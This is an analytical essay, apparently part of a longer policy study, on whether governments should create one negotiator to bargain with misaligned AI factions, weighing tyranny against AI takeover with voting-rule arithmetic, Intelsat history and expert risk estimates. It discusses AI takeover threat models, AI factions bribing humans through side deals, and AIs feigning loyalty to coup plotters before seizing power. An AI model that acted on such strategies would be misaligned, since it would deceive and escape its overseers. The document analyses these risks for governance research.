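### What Kant and Caplan feared

Immanuel Kant wanted lasting peace between states but feared a single state strong enough to impose it, so he recommended a federation. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred separate neighbouring states, even at some risk of war, to one power that had absorbed the rest. He expected such a power's laws to lose force as its territory grew, and the power to become a "soulless despotism" before finally collapsing into anarchy.

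Scholars disagree about what worried Kant about a world state. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating one by force, and Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. On either reading, Kant would have objected less to a negotiator that governments set up by treaty. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, rejects both readings. Kant accepted that most states began in violence, and he judged whether a state was despotic by how it governed, not by how it had started.

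Fang finds two reasons in Kant's work to think that a world state would be more prone to despotism than an ordinary one. Citizens restrain their rulers by watching and publicly criticising them, but they lose interest in decisions that seem remote from their lives. The low turnout in the United Auto Workers' election suggests that this can happen in bodies much smaller than a world state. Rulers also restrain themselves because they have rivals. A king who needs money for wars has to leave merchants and manufacturers some freedom, which gives people a chance to educate themselves and press for reform. A world ruler would have no wars to pay for, and so would lack this reason to allow freedom.

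AI could weaken that second restraint even if the rivals remained. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, its ruler could afford an army without letting people trade freely. Keeping several states would then protect people less than Kant expected, so merging them would remove less protection.

Kant called a government despotic if the people who made its laws also carried them out. The most powerful kind of negotiator would fit that definition, even if voters had elected it, because it would write its own mandate, strike the deals and punish anyone who bypassed it.

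The economist Bryan Caplan made the argument about rivals more concrete in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes had not lasted long. Hitler's regime lost a war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. To last, he argued, a regime therefore needs successors who still believe in it. Foreign influences demoralise future leaders, but a regime with freer neighbours can't shut those influences out without falling behind. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem.

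Caplan also feared any technology that made succession easier. An AI that went on enforcing a dead founder's instructions would do that very well.

In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.05% per decade. Caplan wasn't estimating how much a particular institution would add to the risk, so we can't use his figure for *t*. But he warned that people who want to unite the world against a catastrophe should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat".

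Caplan's warning depends partly on how little he feared other catastrophes. Nuclear war was the only other danger in the book that worried him, and he doubted that AI threatened anyone's life more than air travel did. If the risk of AI takeover is tiny, removing it justifies almost no increase in the risk of tyranny. Someone who thinks takeover is likely could agree with everything Caplan wrote about totalitarianism and still want a single negotiator.

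According to a Cato Institute essay, people who suffered under a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. If a negotiator only had authority to make deals with AIs, people could still move to another country, but they could not escape the negotiator's surveillance by doing so.

### Bostrom's case for global government

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book containing Caplan's chapter, later wrote the best-known argument on the other side. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that would probably devastate civilisation unless the world were much better organised than it is now. One kind would make it easy for an individual to destroy a city, and stopping everyone who might try would take extremely close policing. Another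 would give states a strong incentive to strike first, and preventing that would take global institutions able to hold states to an agreement.

Side deals could resemble either kind. A technician who can sell an AI faction the one secret it needs is a little like the individual who can destroy a city. Governments that each fear a rival will ally with the faction first are more like the states tempted to strike.

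Partial policing might achieve very little against the first kind. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether each of them could kill a million people or everyone. Side deals have a simpler version of the same problem. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of selling a secret, the faction is almost certain to find a seller. If a negotiator completely deters half of them, the faction still has a 99.3% chance of finding one. Partial surveillance could therefore make tyranny much easier while doing little to prevent this kind of takeover.

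Bostrom imagines an extreme form of such surveillance, in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings as they came in, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of what the world produces.

He doesn't say that anyone should build it. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, since a regime with a bad enough ideology might never let people try anything else. He thinks there are serious arguments on both sides and deliberately reaches no overall verdict.

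He does point out that if governments wait for a disaster before they build strong institutions, they may build dangerous ones in a hurry. A more careful project, begun while things are calm, could lower the risk of totalitarianism by making the rushed one unnecessary. The research on states of emergency gives this some support. If governments are going to create a negotiator after the first serious AI attack anyway, we should compare a planned negotiator with an improvised one, and *t* might then be small or even negative.

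### Would a human ruler be better than a misaligned AI?

The value of *r* depends partly on how bad takeover would be. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* opens with the standard argument for alarm, which includes the premise that superhuman AIs would aim for a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. If that premise is right, any tyranny in which most people have lives worth living is better than takeover, and *r* is below 1.

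In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about life under an AI. The paper models a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare but wants what humans produce. If several such AIs compete, people can move to whichever takes the least. A single AI that nobody can escape still does better by letting people keep enough to continue working, provided it is patient. Even an AI with no long-term interest in humans might have to pay them in advance, because it can't steal goods that nobody has made yet. The worst outcome requires that humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI cares little about the future.

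These incentives, like those in Salib and Goldstein's model, disappear once humans have nothing the AI wants. When robots can do the work, people may be worth less to the AI than the land and electricity they use. A human ruler with an AI workforce would have just as little economic reason to treat people well, so what happened to them would depend mainly on what the ruler wanted.

Optimists about human rulers point out that nearly everyone wishes other people more good than harm, if only slightly. Past dictators were often cruel because they feared being overthrown. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals could feel safe, and might be so rich that 1% of the ruler's wealth would make everyone else better off than anyone is today. Some expect a secure ruler to become kinder over time.

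Pessimists have more history to draw on. Leopold II did little harm in Belgium, where he was a constitutional monarch, but his rule was murderous in the Congo, where nobody could restrain him. He wanted Congolese labour, which a ruler with robots would not need. But people can be harmed even when nobody needs their labour. The United States had no use for the Cherokees, but it wanted their land and forced them off it. A ruler would also choose how the AI behaved, and might well choose to be flattered. After a few decades of flattery, the ruler could hold very strange beliefs that nobody was in a position to correct.

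No ruler has ever been completely secure, so we can't settle this from psychology or history. Most people would probably prefer an average human to an AI with alien goals, but the average outcome could depend heavily on the worst rulers. Suppose 95% of possible tyrants would create a future one-fifth as bad as AI takeover, and the other 5% are sadists whose future would be ten times as bad as takeover. The average *r* is then 0.69, just under the break-even point in the earlier example, and the sadists account for more than 70% of it. If 6% are sadists instead, *r* rises to 0.79 and the negotiator is no longer worth having. People who plot to seize power are unlikely to be a random sample of humanity, which is a reason to worry about the sadists even if they are rare.

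### How likely is takeover?

Experts disagree about takeover risk by enough to change how it compares with the risk of a lasting human tyranny. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called it "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes government intervention will make the risk lower. A week later, he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

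Christiano defines takeover as a situation where AIs pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can't stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. His estimate therefore includes some outcomes much less bad than extinction.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who organises the lectures, warned at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

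Anthropic is much less worried about the models it had in the summer. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, it said it expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about, and that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed those claims in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although it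 made no redactions.

METR looked at a related danger in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

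METR and Christiano disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because METR was assessing models that existed in July, while Christiano was forecasting what might exist over the next one to three years. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If models are safe mainly because they can't do much damage, they won't stay safe as they improve.

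Sceptics could still be right. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, but their estimate dates from 2024, before the recent progress that alarmed Christiano. Thompson doubts that even an unstoppable AI would necessarily be a catastrophe, but uses a model that doesn't estimate how likely takeover is.

Takeover risk is also only an upper limit on *a*, because a negotiator can't prevent takeovers by an AI that needs nothing from humans. If AI factions need human help in half of all takeovers, and a negotiator would stop half of those, it would prevent a quarter of the total risk. If *t* stays at 7 points, the break-even *r* depends on the starting takeover risk as follows.

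| Chance of takeover without a negotiator | Fall in that chance (*a*) | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 points | 0.29 |
| 20% | 5 points | 0.71 |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 1.79 |

If the risk of AI takeover is 8%, a single negotiator makes sense only if a lasting human tyranny would be much less bad than takeover. If the risk is about 50%, as Christiano estimates, a negotiator makes sense even if tyranny would be somewhat worse.

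Even a quarter may be too high, though, and Christiano's short timescale weakens the case for a negotiator. Europe's common air travel agreement with the United States took fifteen years. If takeover happens within three years, governments probably won't have a working negotiator in time, and *a* will be close to zero however high the risk is. A negotiator would be most useful if the danger were serious but several years away.

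We have even less evidence for estimating *t*. If a negotiator raised the risk of tyranny by the same proportion as Lührmann and Rooney found for democratic erosion during emergencies, a 5% risk would become 8.75%. With *a* at 5 points, the break-even *r* would be 1.33. But most democratic erosion is much milder than a lasting tyranny over the whole world, and a negotiator with access to powerful AI could easily raise the risk by more.

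### A negotiator could raise both risks

An attempt at tyranny can also lead to AI takeover, although the example treats the two as alternatives. Plotters who use AIs to seize power have to trust them, because they can't ask other people, most of whom would oppose the plan, to check the AIs' work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned that AIs which had only pretended to be loyal could then take power for themselves.

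Suppose a negotiator directly lowers the risk of AI takeover by 5 percentage points but adds a 7-point risk that its officers stage a successful coup. If AIs end up in control after 30% of those coups, takeover risk falls by 2.9 points and the risk of human tyranny rises by 4.9, which lowers the break-even *r* from 0.71 to 0.59. If AIs end up in control after more than five-sevenths of the coups, the negotiator raises both risks. A high share is plausible because the officers could most easily get help from a faction they already knew to be misaligned.

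A successful coup could also be a sign that the AIs were fairly well aligned. If they could take over a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, their makers had presumably managed to make them obedient. But a patient misaligned AI would obey at first too, so its obedience should not reassure the new ruler much. The coup might also end the race between companies at home, although the race with other countries could continue.

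Tyranny is possible even without a negotiator. A general or company executive could make a side deal with a faction and use its help to seize power. A negotiator that stopped such deals would reduce this risk, but its own officers might use their positions to seize power. The term *t* is the risk the negotiator adds minus the risk it removes. It could be negative if the officers' powers were weak enough and the negotiator still stopped most side deals.

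Some safeguards reduce both risks. An audit for hidden loyalties might catch an AI secretly working for an executive or for itself, and good computer security makes it harder for such an AI to tamper with other systems. Other measures reduce one risk but increase another. A president who fears a coup by an AI company might put loyal allies in charge of it, which makes a presidential coup easier. The president might also speed up AI development to stay ahead of foreign rivals, leaving less time to check whether the AIs are aligned.

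### Could people get out again?

How long a tyranny lasts is a separate question from how likely it is to begin. A tyranny with a 10% chance of ending in each decade has a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the chance of ending is only 0.1% per decade, those figures rise to 99% and 90%. Only the second case comes close to lock-in, though both would be terrible to live under.

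An AI takeover would probably be harder to reverse than human tyranny. AIs don't age, they can copy themselves, and if they killed everyone, nobody would be left to recover. A human ruler may die, quarrel with allies or change their mind. This difference is a reason to set *r* below 1 even if daily life would be equally bad under either, but it is a much weaker reason if the ruler leaves an AI to enforce the same orders forever.

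Suppose a permanent tyranny is as bad as takeover, while one that people eventually overthrow is only 5% as bad. If 40% of tyrannies become permanent, *r* averages 0.43, which is below the break-even point of 0.71. If 80% do, it averages 0.81, which is above it. Making tyranny easier to undo could therefore justify a negotiator even if tyranny remained just as likely.

Ways of undoing a human tyranny would have to work quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. They expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while people think and hold elections at their usual speed. At that rate of progress, a four-year term like that of the Director-General in MIRI's draft treaty would cover at least forty years'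 worth of new technology. An official who was harmless on taking office could be impossible to remove by the end of the term. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, will work only if people adopt them before the intelligence explosion.

Governments may find that they can't close the negotiator once they have created it. That would normally be a good reason to wait and learn more, since they could still create it later. Bostrom replies that surveillance systems and international institutions take years to build, and the warning might come only days before governments need them. Governments could build the systems early and leave them mostly switched off, but he accepts that this would still risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later leader could switch them on.

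Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it cannot run without permission from several independent parties. If a negotiator depended on such a system, any one of those parties could stop it from watching people. This safeguard would work, but only as long as the negotiator's leaders could not choose, pay or threaten the people whose permission they needed.

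## Can humans act together without putting one body in charge?

Requiring several independent parties to agree makes it harder for an AI faction or an ambitious official to push through a bad decision, but it also makes good decisions harder to reach. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent* around this trade-off. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they worked out how many members of a group a sensible person would require to agree before the group could act.

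### How many people should have to agree?

Buchanan and Tullock choose how many people must agree to a decision by minimizing the sum of two costs. The first is the harm that other people's decisions do to you. It falls as more people must agree, and reaches zero when everyone must, because you would refuse to be harmed. The second is the cost of reaching a decision, including the value of good bargains that never happen. It rises as more people must agree, steeply so near unanimity. If any four of five neighbours can approve a plan, they can ignore a fifth who demands too much, but if all five must approve, each can hold out for the entire gain.

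Suppose nine delegates vote on deals with AI factions. When a deal is bad, each delegate has a 20% chance of having been captured and votes for it only in that case. When a deal is good, each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing it. If the delegates fail independently and a deal needs *k* votes, the chance that a bad one passes is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,9-j}.$$

The chance that a good deal fails is the same sum, starting from $10-k$ instead of $k$.

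| Votes needed | Bad deal passes | Good deal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | almost never |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 56% |
| 9 | almost never | 87% |

A single negotiator with the same weaknesses would accept 20% of bad deals and refuse 20% of good ones. A committee that needs five votes to approve a deal would make both mistakes much less often. Requiring seven votes makes capture very unlikely, but the committee would then refuse about a quarter of the good deals.

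When one delegate's vote is enough, a faction needs to win over only one delegate, just as it would need only one of several separate companies. Buchanan and Tullock distinguished this rule from dictatorship and thought it worse for most people. If any resident could order road repairs at public expense, taxpayers would pay for far more repairs than if one commissioner decided. That is a good argument for having a single negotiator rather than letting any delegate act for everyone, but a committee is better than either.

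The right number of votes depends on how much harm a bad deal would do. If good and bad deals are equally common, five votes are best until a bad deal does four times as much harm as losing a good one. Six are best from there up to 64 times, and seven up to about 1,000 times. Unanimity is best only beyond about 16,000 times. Giving an AI a permanent right to copy itself might justify requiring seven or eight votes, while an ordinary transfer of computing power probably wouldn't. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expected people to insist on near-unanimity for changes to their basic rights and to accept less for routine government business.

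The table probably makes unanimity look better than it is, because it counts every refusal as an honest mistake. A delegate with a veto also has a reason to hold out for a bigger share. If that raised each delegate's chance of refusing to 40%, 99% of good deals would fail. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point to towns where the owners of a fifth of the property near a piece of land can block a change in its use. Consent from the other four-fifths is much easier to get than consent from everyone, because no single owner's consent is essential.

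All these figures assume that the delegates fail independently. Suppose instead that all nine follow the advice of the same AI system, and that a faction has a 20% chance of corrupting it. A bad deal then gets either nine votes or none, so it passes 20% of the time whether it needs five votes or all nine, and the committee is as easy to capture as a single negotiator. Even a 2% chance of such a shared failure would raise the risk under the seven-vote rule from 0.03% to about 2%. Dal Bó's almost-free bribes could have a similar effect under any rule that doesn't require unanimity.

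Using three separate advisers, each serving three delegates, would help. If each adviser had a 20% chance of corruption, a bad deal that needed seven votes would pass only 0.8% of the time, because the faction would have to corrupt all three. If the deal needed five votes, corrupting two advisers would be enough, and the chance would be about 10%. But if the advisers' mistakes also caused the delegates' wrong refusals, nearly half of good deals would fail under the seven-vote rule. Adding delegates would not change this unless they had a new source of advice.

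### "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill's plan for governments to share control of advanced AI combines several of these protections. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. The project would build AI rather than bargain with it, but a negotiator could adopt its voting rules. MacAskill tentatively thinks the idea is feasible and desirable, but he says the details are almost certainly wrong and that he doesn't currently plan to research it further.

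The project would have nine founders: the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making chips. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could buy shares but not vote.

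Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries can get most of the benefits of an international project by having real influence over only a few decisions, and that the United States is more likely to agree if it runs the project from day to day.

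In the earlier example, a rule requiring six of nine votes let through 0.3% of bad deals and blocked 9% of good ones. If one of the six has to be the United States, those figures become 0.2% and 25%. An American veto blocks many more good deals and stops few additional bad ones, although the United States would be unlikely to join without it. The larger danger comes from decisions that the United States can make alone. MacAskill's plan isn't about agreements with AI systems, so he doesn't list them as major decisions. If the project started to bargain with AI factions under these rules, the American representative could become a single negotiator by default.

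The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix is weaker than his main proposal because it leaves out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. Suppose companies bought all of the 23% on sale, and only voting shares counted towards the total. The United States would then have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is just over the two-thirds needed to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Restoring the requirement for founders' agreement would fix this.

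MacAskill also wants physical safeguards to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once they contain AGI. Half of them would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. He doesn't specify whether one country could use the switches alone. If it could, they would be a strong defence against an American power grab but would also make sabotage easy. If a faction that wanted to shut down a rival had an independent 20% chance of capturing each of nine founders, it would have an 87% chance of capturing at least one. If several founders had to act together, sabotage would be harder, but so would stopping a sudden seizure of power.

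If the technology allows, the founders would also encrypt the AI's weights and divide them among themselves, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This is close to Buterin's suggestion of splitting a model between jurisdictions. Encryption would protect a stored model well, but the founders would normally have to unlock the model to use it, and a government that controlled the building could try to copy it while it was unlocked.

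The whole arrangement would be temporary. Governments would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The draft doesn't say what would happen if they missed the deadline.

### How Intelsat's temporary terms ended

Intelsat missed its own deadline by three years. It began in 1964 with eleven countries and was dominated by Comsat, a private company that the US Congress had authorised to build a global satellite system. Comsat held over half of the shares, managed the satellites and cast the American vote.

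The founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave members votes in proportion to their shares. Comsat could win ordinary votes alone. On budgets, major contracts and several other matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat needed some support, but the other members could not outvote it. If the largest member had 52%, as in MacAskill's plan, this rule would require 64.5%, which is close to his two-thirds. Unlike MacAskill's draft, the treaty also had a remedy for deadlock, which lowered the margin to 8.5 points if members failed to agree on certain urgent matters within sixty days.

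Governments hoped to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation in the last part of the negotiations, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that Leonard Marks, the delegation's first chairman, had expected to finish in a single conference. The talks took 27 months, and a proposal from Japan and Australia provided the breakthrough. The new agreement took effect in February 1973.

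The temporary terms stayed in force until something replaced them, so delay kept Comsat in charge. COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a draft paper for the American delegation, noted that the terms didn't explain what would happen to members that chose not to join the new organisation. Comsat also had an effective veto over its own replacement. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), the new terms needed approval from two-thirds of the members, who also had to hold two-thirds of the shares.

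The United States nevertheless gave up a great deal. The new agreement capped any one governor's share of the vote at 40%. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their shares. A member with 40% could still block a two-thirds majority, but on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could overrule it.

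In return, Comsat kept most of its management role for another six years. The United States also had to let members build regional satellite systems, although it had wanted a single global one. Intelsat would judge whether a regional system would do it serious economic harm, but its judgement would not be binding. By 1985, American regulators were approving private competitors to Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if the other members objected. Intelsat could hardly have an exclusive role when its largest member could ignore it without penalty.

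Washburn thought Comsat gave way because its managers were forward-looking and knew the company's share would shrink as more countries joined. Membership grew from 69 to 79 during the talks. Washburn was looking back after fourteen years and had good reason to be proud of the outcome, but the explanation is plausible. A satellite network becomes more useful as more countries build ground stations, so the United States still needed its partners.

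An AGI project could have the opposite effect, because the country in control might no longer need its partners' chips, money or engineers once it had built a superintelligence. Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give up a veto, but it is a poor guide to how a country would act just after gaining an overwhelming advantage. Before they help build AGI, the other founding countries in MacAskill's proposal would be wise to settle what happens if the talks fail, while they can still withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips.

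### A veto without a negotiator

Astronomers have a much simpler approach to contact with another civilisation. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), scientists who confirm a signal should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. Nobody should reply until international consultations, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, have considered whether to answer and what to say.

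The declaration leaves the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement. It therefore instructs everyone to stay silent without giving anyone the authority to negotiate. When the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced the declaration in June, it described replying as a decision for all of humanity, a principle that dates from its first declaration in 1989. The academy's committee drafted principles for sending a reply in 1995, but 31 years later the consultation procedure still had to be worked out.

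The rule isn't binding either. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the drafters chose to treat it as the shared responsibility of everyone in the field rather than ask organisations to sign it. The strictness of the section on replies also changed during drafting. A 2024 draft used stronger wording than the 2010 version, and an August 2025 draft was milder. The drafters invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft and received 30 responses. The final version is a plain instruction not to reply, but it covers only answers to a confirmed signal, so it doesn't restrict people who send messages into space without having detected one.

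A similar rule for AI factions would need no director, police force or treasury, so nobody could use it to seize power. It would also stop a frightened company from accepting the first offer it received.

However, humans could not accept any offer until they had agreed on how to consult. Astronomers can wait a few more months to answer a signal that may have travelled for decades, but a faction's warning about an attack tomorrow is useless next month. One solution would be to borrow Intelsat's remedy for deadlock and require seven of nine votes at first but only six after a few days. Under the earlier assumptions, this would cut the share of good deals that fail from 26% to 9%, but raise the share of bad deals that pass from 0.03% to 0.3%. A faction might also stall until the threshold fell.

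The rule would also be much easier to break. Few people have a transmitter powerful enough to reach another star, but more than a billion use AI, and a secret reply to a faction might look like any other conversation. Whoever wrote the rule would have to rely on companies' records to find violations, or accept that it would mostly restrain people who were willing to follow it.

The declaration's advice on checking discoveries would transfer more easily. It says scientists should ideally have more than one organisation check a discovery, using different instruments and methods, before they announce it. Governments could likewise have separate teams check a faction's evidence, and keep those teams from sharing an AI adviser. They might have to delay publishing the evidence if the faction was informing on a rival that could retaliate.

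### Separate jobs for separate bodies

If people do want someone with the authority to accept agreements on humanity's behalf, they can still divide the work. One body could negotiate agreements, another ratify them, a third punish side deals and a fourth audit the other three.

Separating negotiation from ratification works much like requiring more votes. If each body has an independent 20% chance of capture, a bad deal gets past both only 4% of the time. But if each also independently refuses 20% of good deals, 36% of good deals fail. Ratification can strengthen a negotiator's position, as Schelling and Putnam argued, but it also takes time, and the faction has to trust more people with its secrets.

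An auditor that can expose deals but not block them could add protection without adding as much deadlock. Suppose the auditor also has a 20% chance of being captured and, when it isn't captured, exposes nine out of ten bad deals in time for someone to cancel them. About 1% of bad deals would then get past all three bodies. The auditor would be much less useful if it found the problem only after an irreversible concession had taken effect.

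Enforcement is the most dangerous job to delegate, because it comes with surveillance and the power to punish. National police and courts could do it, as under MIRI's draft treaty, so that negotiators couldn't prosecute their critics. But enforcement would then be uneven, and a faction could look for side deals in whichever country was least likely to notice.

These bodies protect people only if they are independent in practice. In Intelsat's early years, a committee supervised Comsat's management of the satellites, but Comsat held over half the votes. It did need other members' support on some matters, including its own pay. The 1971 agreement went further. It created four bodies and forbade each to interfere with the others' work. Such a rule would mean little in a negotiator for humanity if one government chose the people who ran all four. Dividing the work can also let each body blame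 the others, as Sania and colleagues found when several organisations shared responsibility for surveillance.

### Several negotiators with common limits

Another possibility is a coordinated mandate, under which companies and governments keep bargaining for themselves but obey the same limits. This could prevent much of the undercutting that makes a single negotiator attractive. The two companies that competed to supply an AI faction with computing power ended up with none of the surplus. If both had been required to insist on at least 40% of it, they would have got 40% without either gaining a monopoly. That is not much less than the 50% they could expect by merging.

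The minimum would be hard to set well. Nobody can observe the surplus directly, so the rule would probably have to state a price. Too high a price would block deals that could have helped both sides, and if the faction knew the minimum, it would have no reason to offer more. Companies could also cheat by adding free extras, such as better security or faster chips.

Limits on each deal can also fail when many people make deals. If each of fifty companies may give a faction 1,000 chips, the faction can end up with 50,000 without anyone breaking a rule. Preventing this would take a shared register and a cap on the total. The register's staff would have far less power than an exclusive negotiator, but they would have some. They could falsify entries or leak them.

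Common limits reduce the damage that one captured company can do, but they don't make companies harder to capture. If each of nine companies has a 20% chance of cooperating, the faction still has an 87% chance of finding a willing partner. The limits should therefore require several other bodies to approve before any company hands over something that could be disastrous by itself, such as a copy of a dangerous model. Bengio's laboratories would need a similar rule if they started making deals as well as building defences.

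The clinic experiment by Paliskara and colleagues gives some reason for optimism about common instructions, although nobody in it was looking for gaps to exploit.

### Authority that expires

An expiry clause would force a negotiator's officers to ask for their powers again. But if the negotiator's promises might expire too, they are worth less to an AI faction. Suppose a faction wants ten years of computing power, but the negotiator can guarantee only five and the faction sees a 50% chance of renewal for another five. On average it would get 7.5 years, so it would want about a third more computing power per year to make up for the risk. A negotiator could avoid most of this problem by letting its authority to make new deals expire while separate trustees continued to fulfill the old ones.

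What happens on the final day matters more than the date. Under Intelsat's approach, the old terms continue until everyone agrees on new ones, so whoever benefits from the old terms can drag out the talks. If the powers end instead, a faction can wait for that day or start a crisis just before it, when governments would be tempted to renew everything without much thought. Ending the powers is probably safer for people who fear tyranny, as long as the surveillance stops too.

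The number of votes required for renewal involves the same trade-off as the number required for a deal. If renewal needs seven of nine delegates and each wrongly refuses 20% of the time, a useful negotiator has a 60% chance of losing its powers by the third renewal. If it needs five, the chance falls to 6%, but officers who want to stay in power have to win over fewer people.

The term should also be short. MacAskill would allow up to five years after AGI, the period when he expects technology to advance fastest. Governments could instead ask for renewal every few months, but the delegates might then start approving it out of habit.

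### What exists in December 2026

No government or international body appears to have the authority to bargain with AI systems on behalf of humanity, and none of the main international initiatives under discussion would create that authority.

The most prominent proposal is the Manchester Compact, which British prime minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to it in 2027, during Britain's presidency, The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls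 for global action* (2026) reports. Britain will seek that agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The compact is still a proposal. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. Even if every G20 member signed, the principles would cover how humans supervise AI but not who could make an agreement with a system that had escaped supervision.

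UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a more ambitious timetable on 23 November, when he called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could eventually include rules for dealing with AI factions, but his call doesn't authorize anyone to negotiate with one.

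Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

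Those alerts come closest to a starting point for a rule that nobody answers a misaligned AI's offer alone. The signatories could agree to treat such an offer as a serious incident, and require whoever receives one to report it and consult the others before replying. This wouldn't require a new institution. But the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, so a faction that wanted a private deal could still approach some of the world's most powerful governments and companies.
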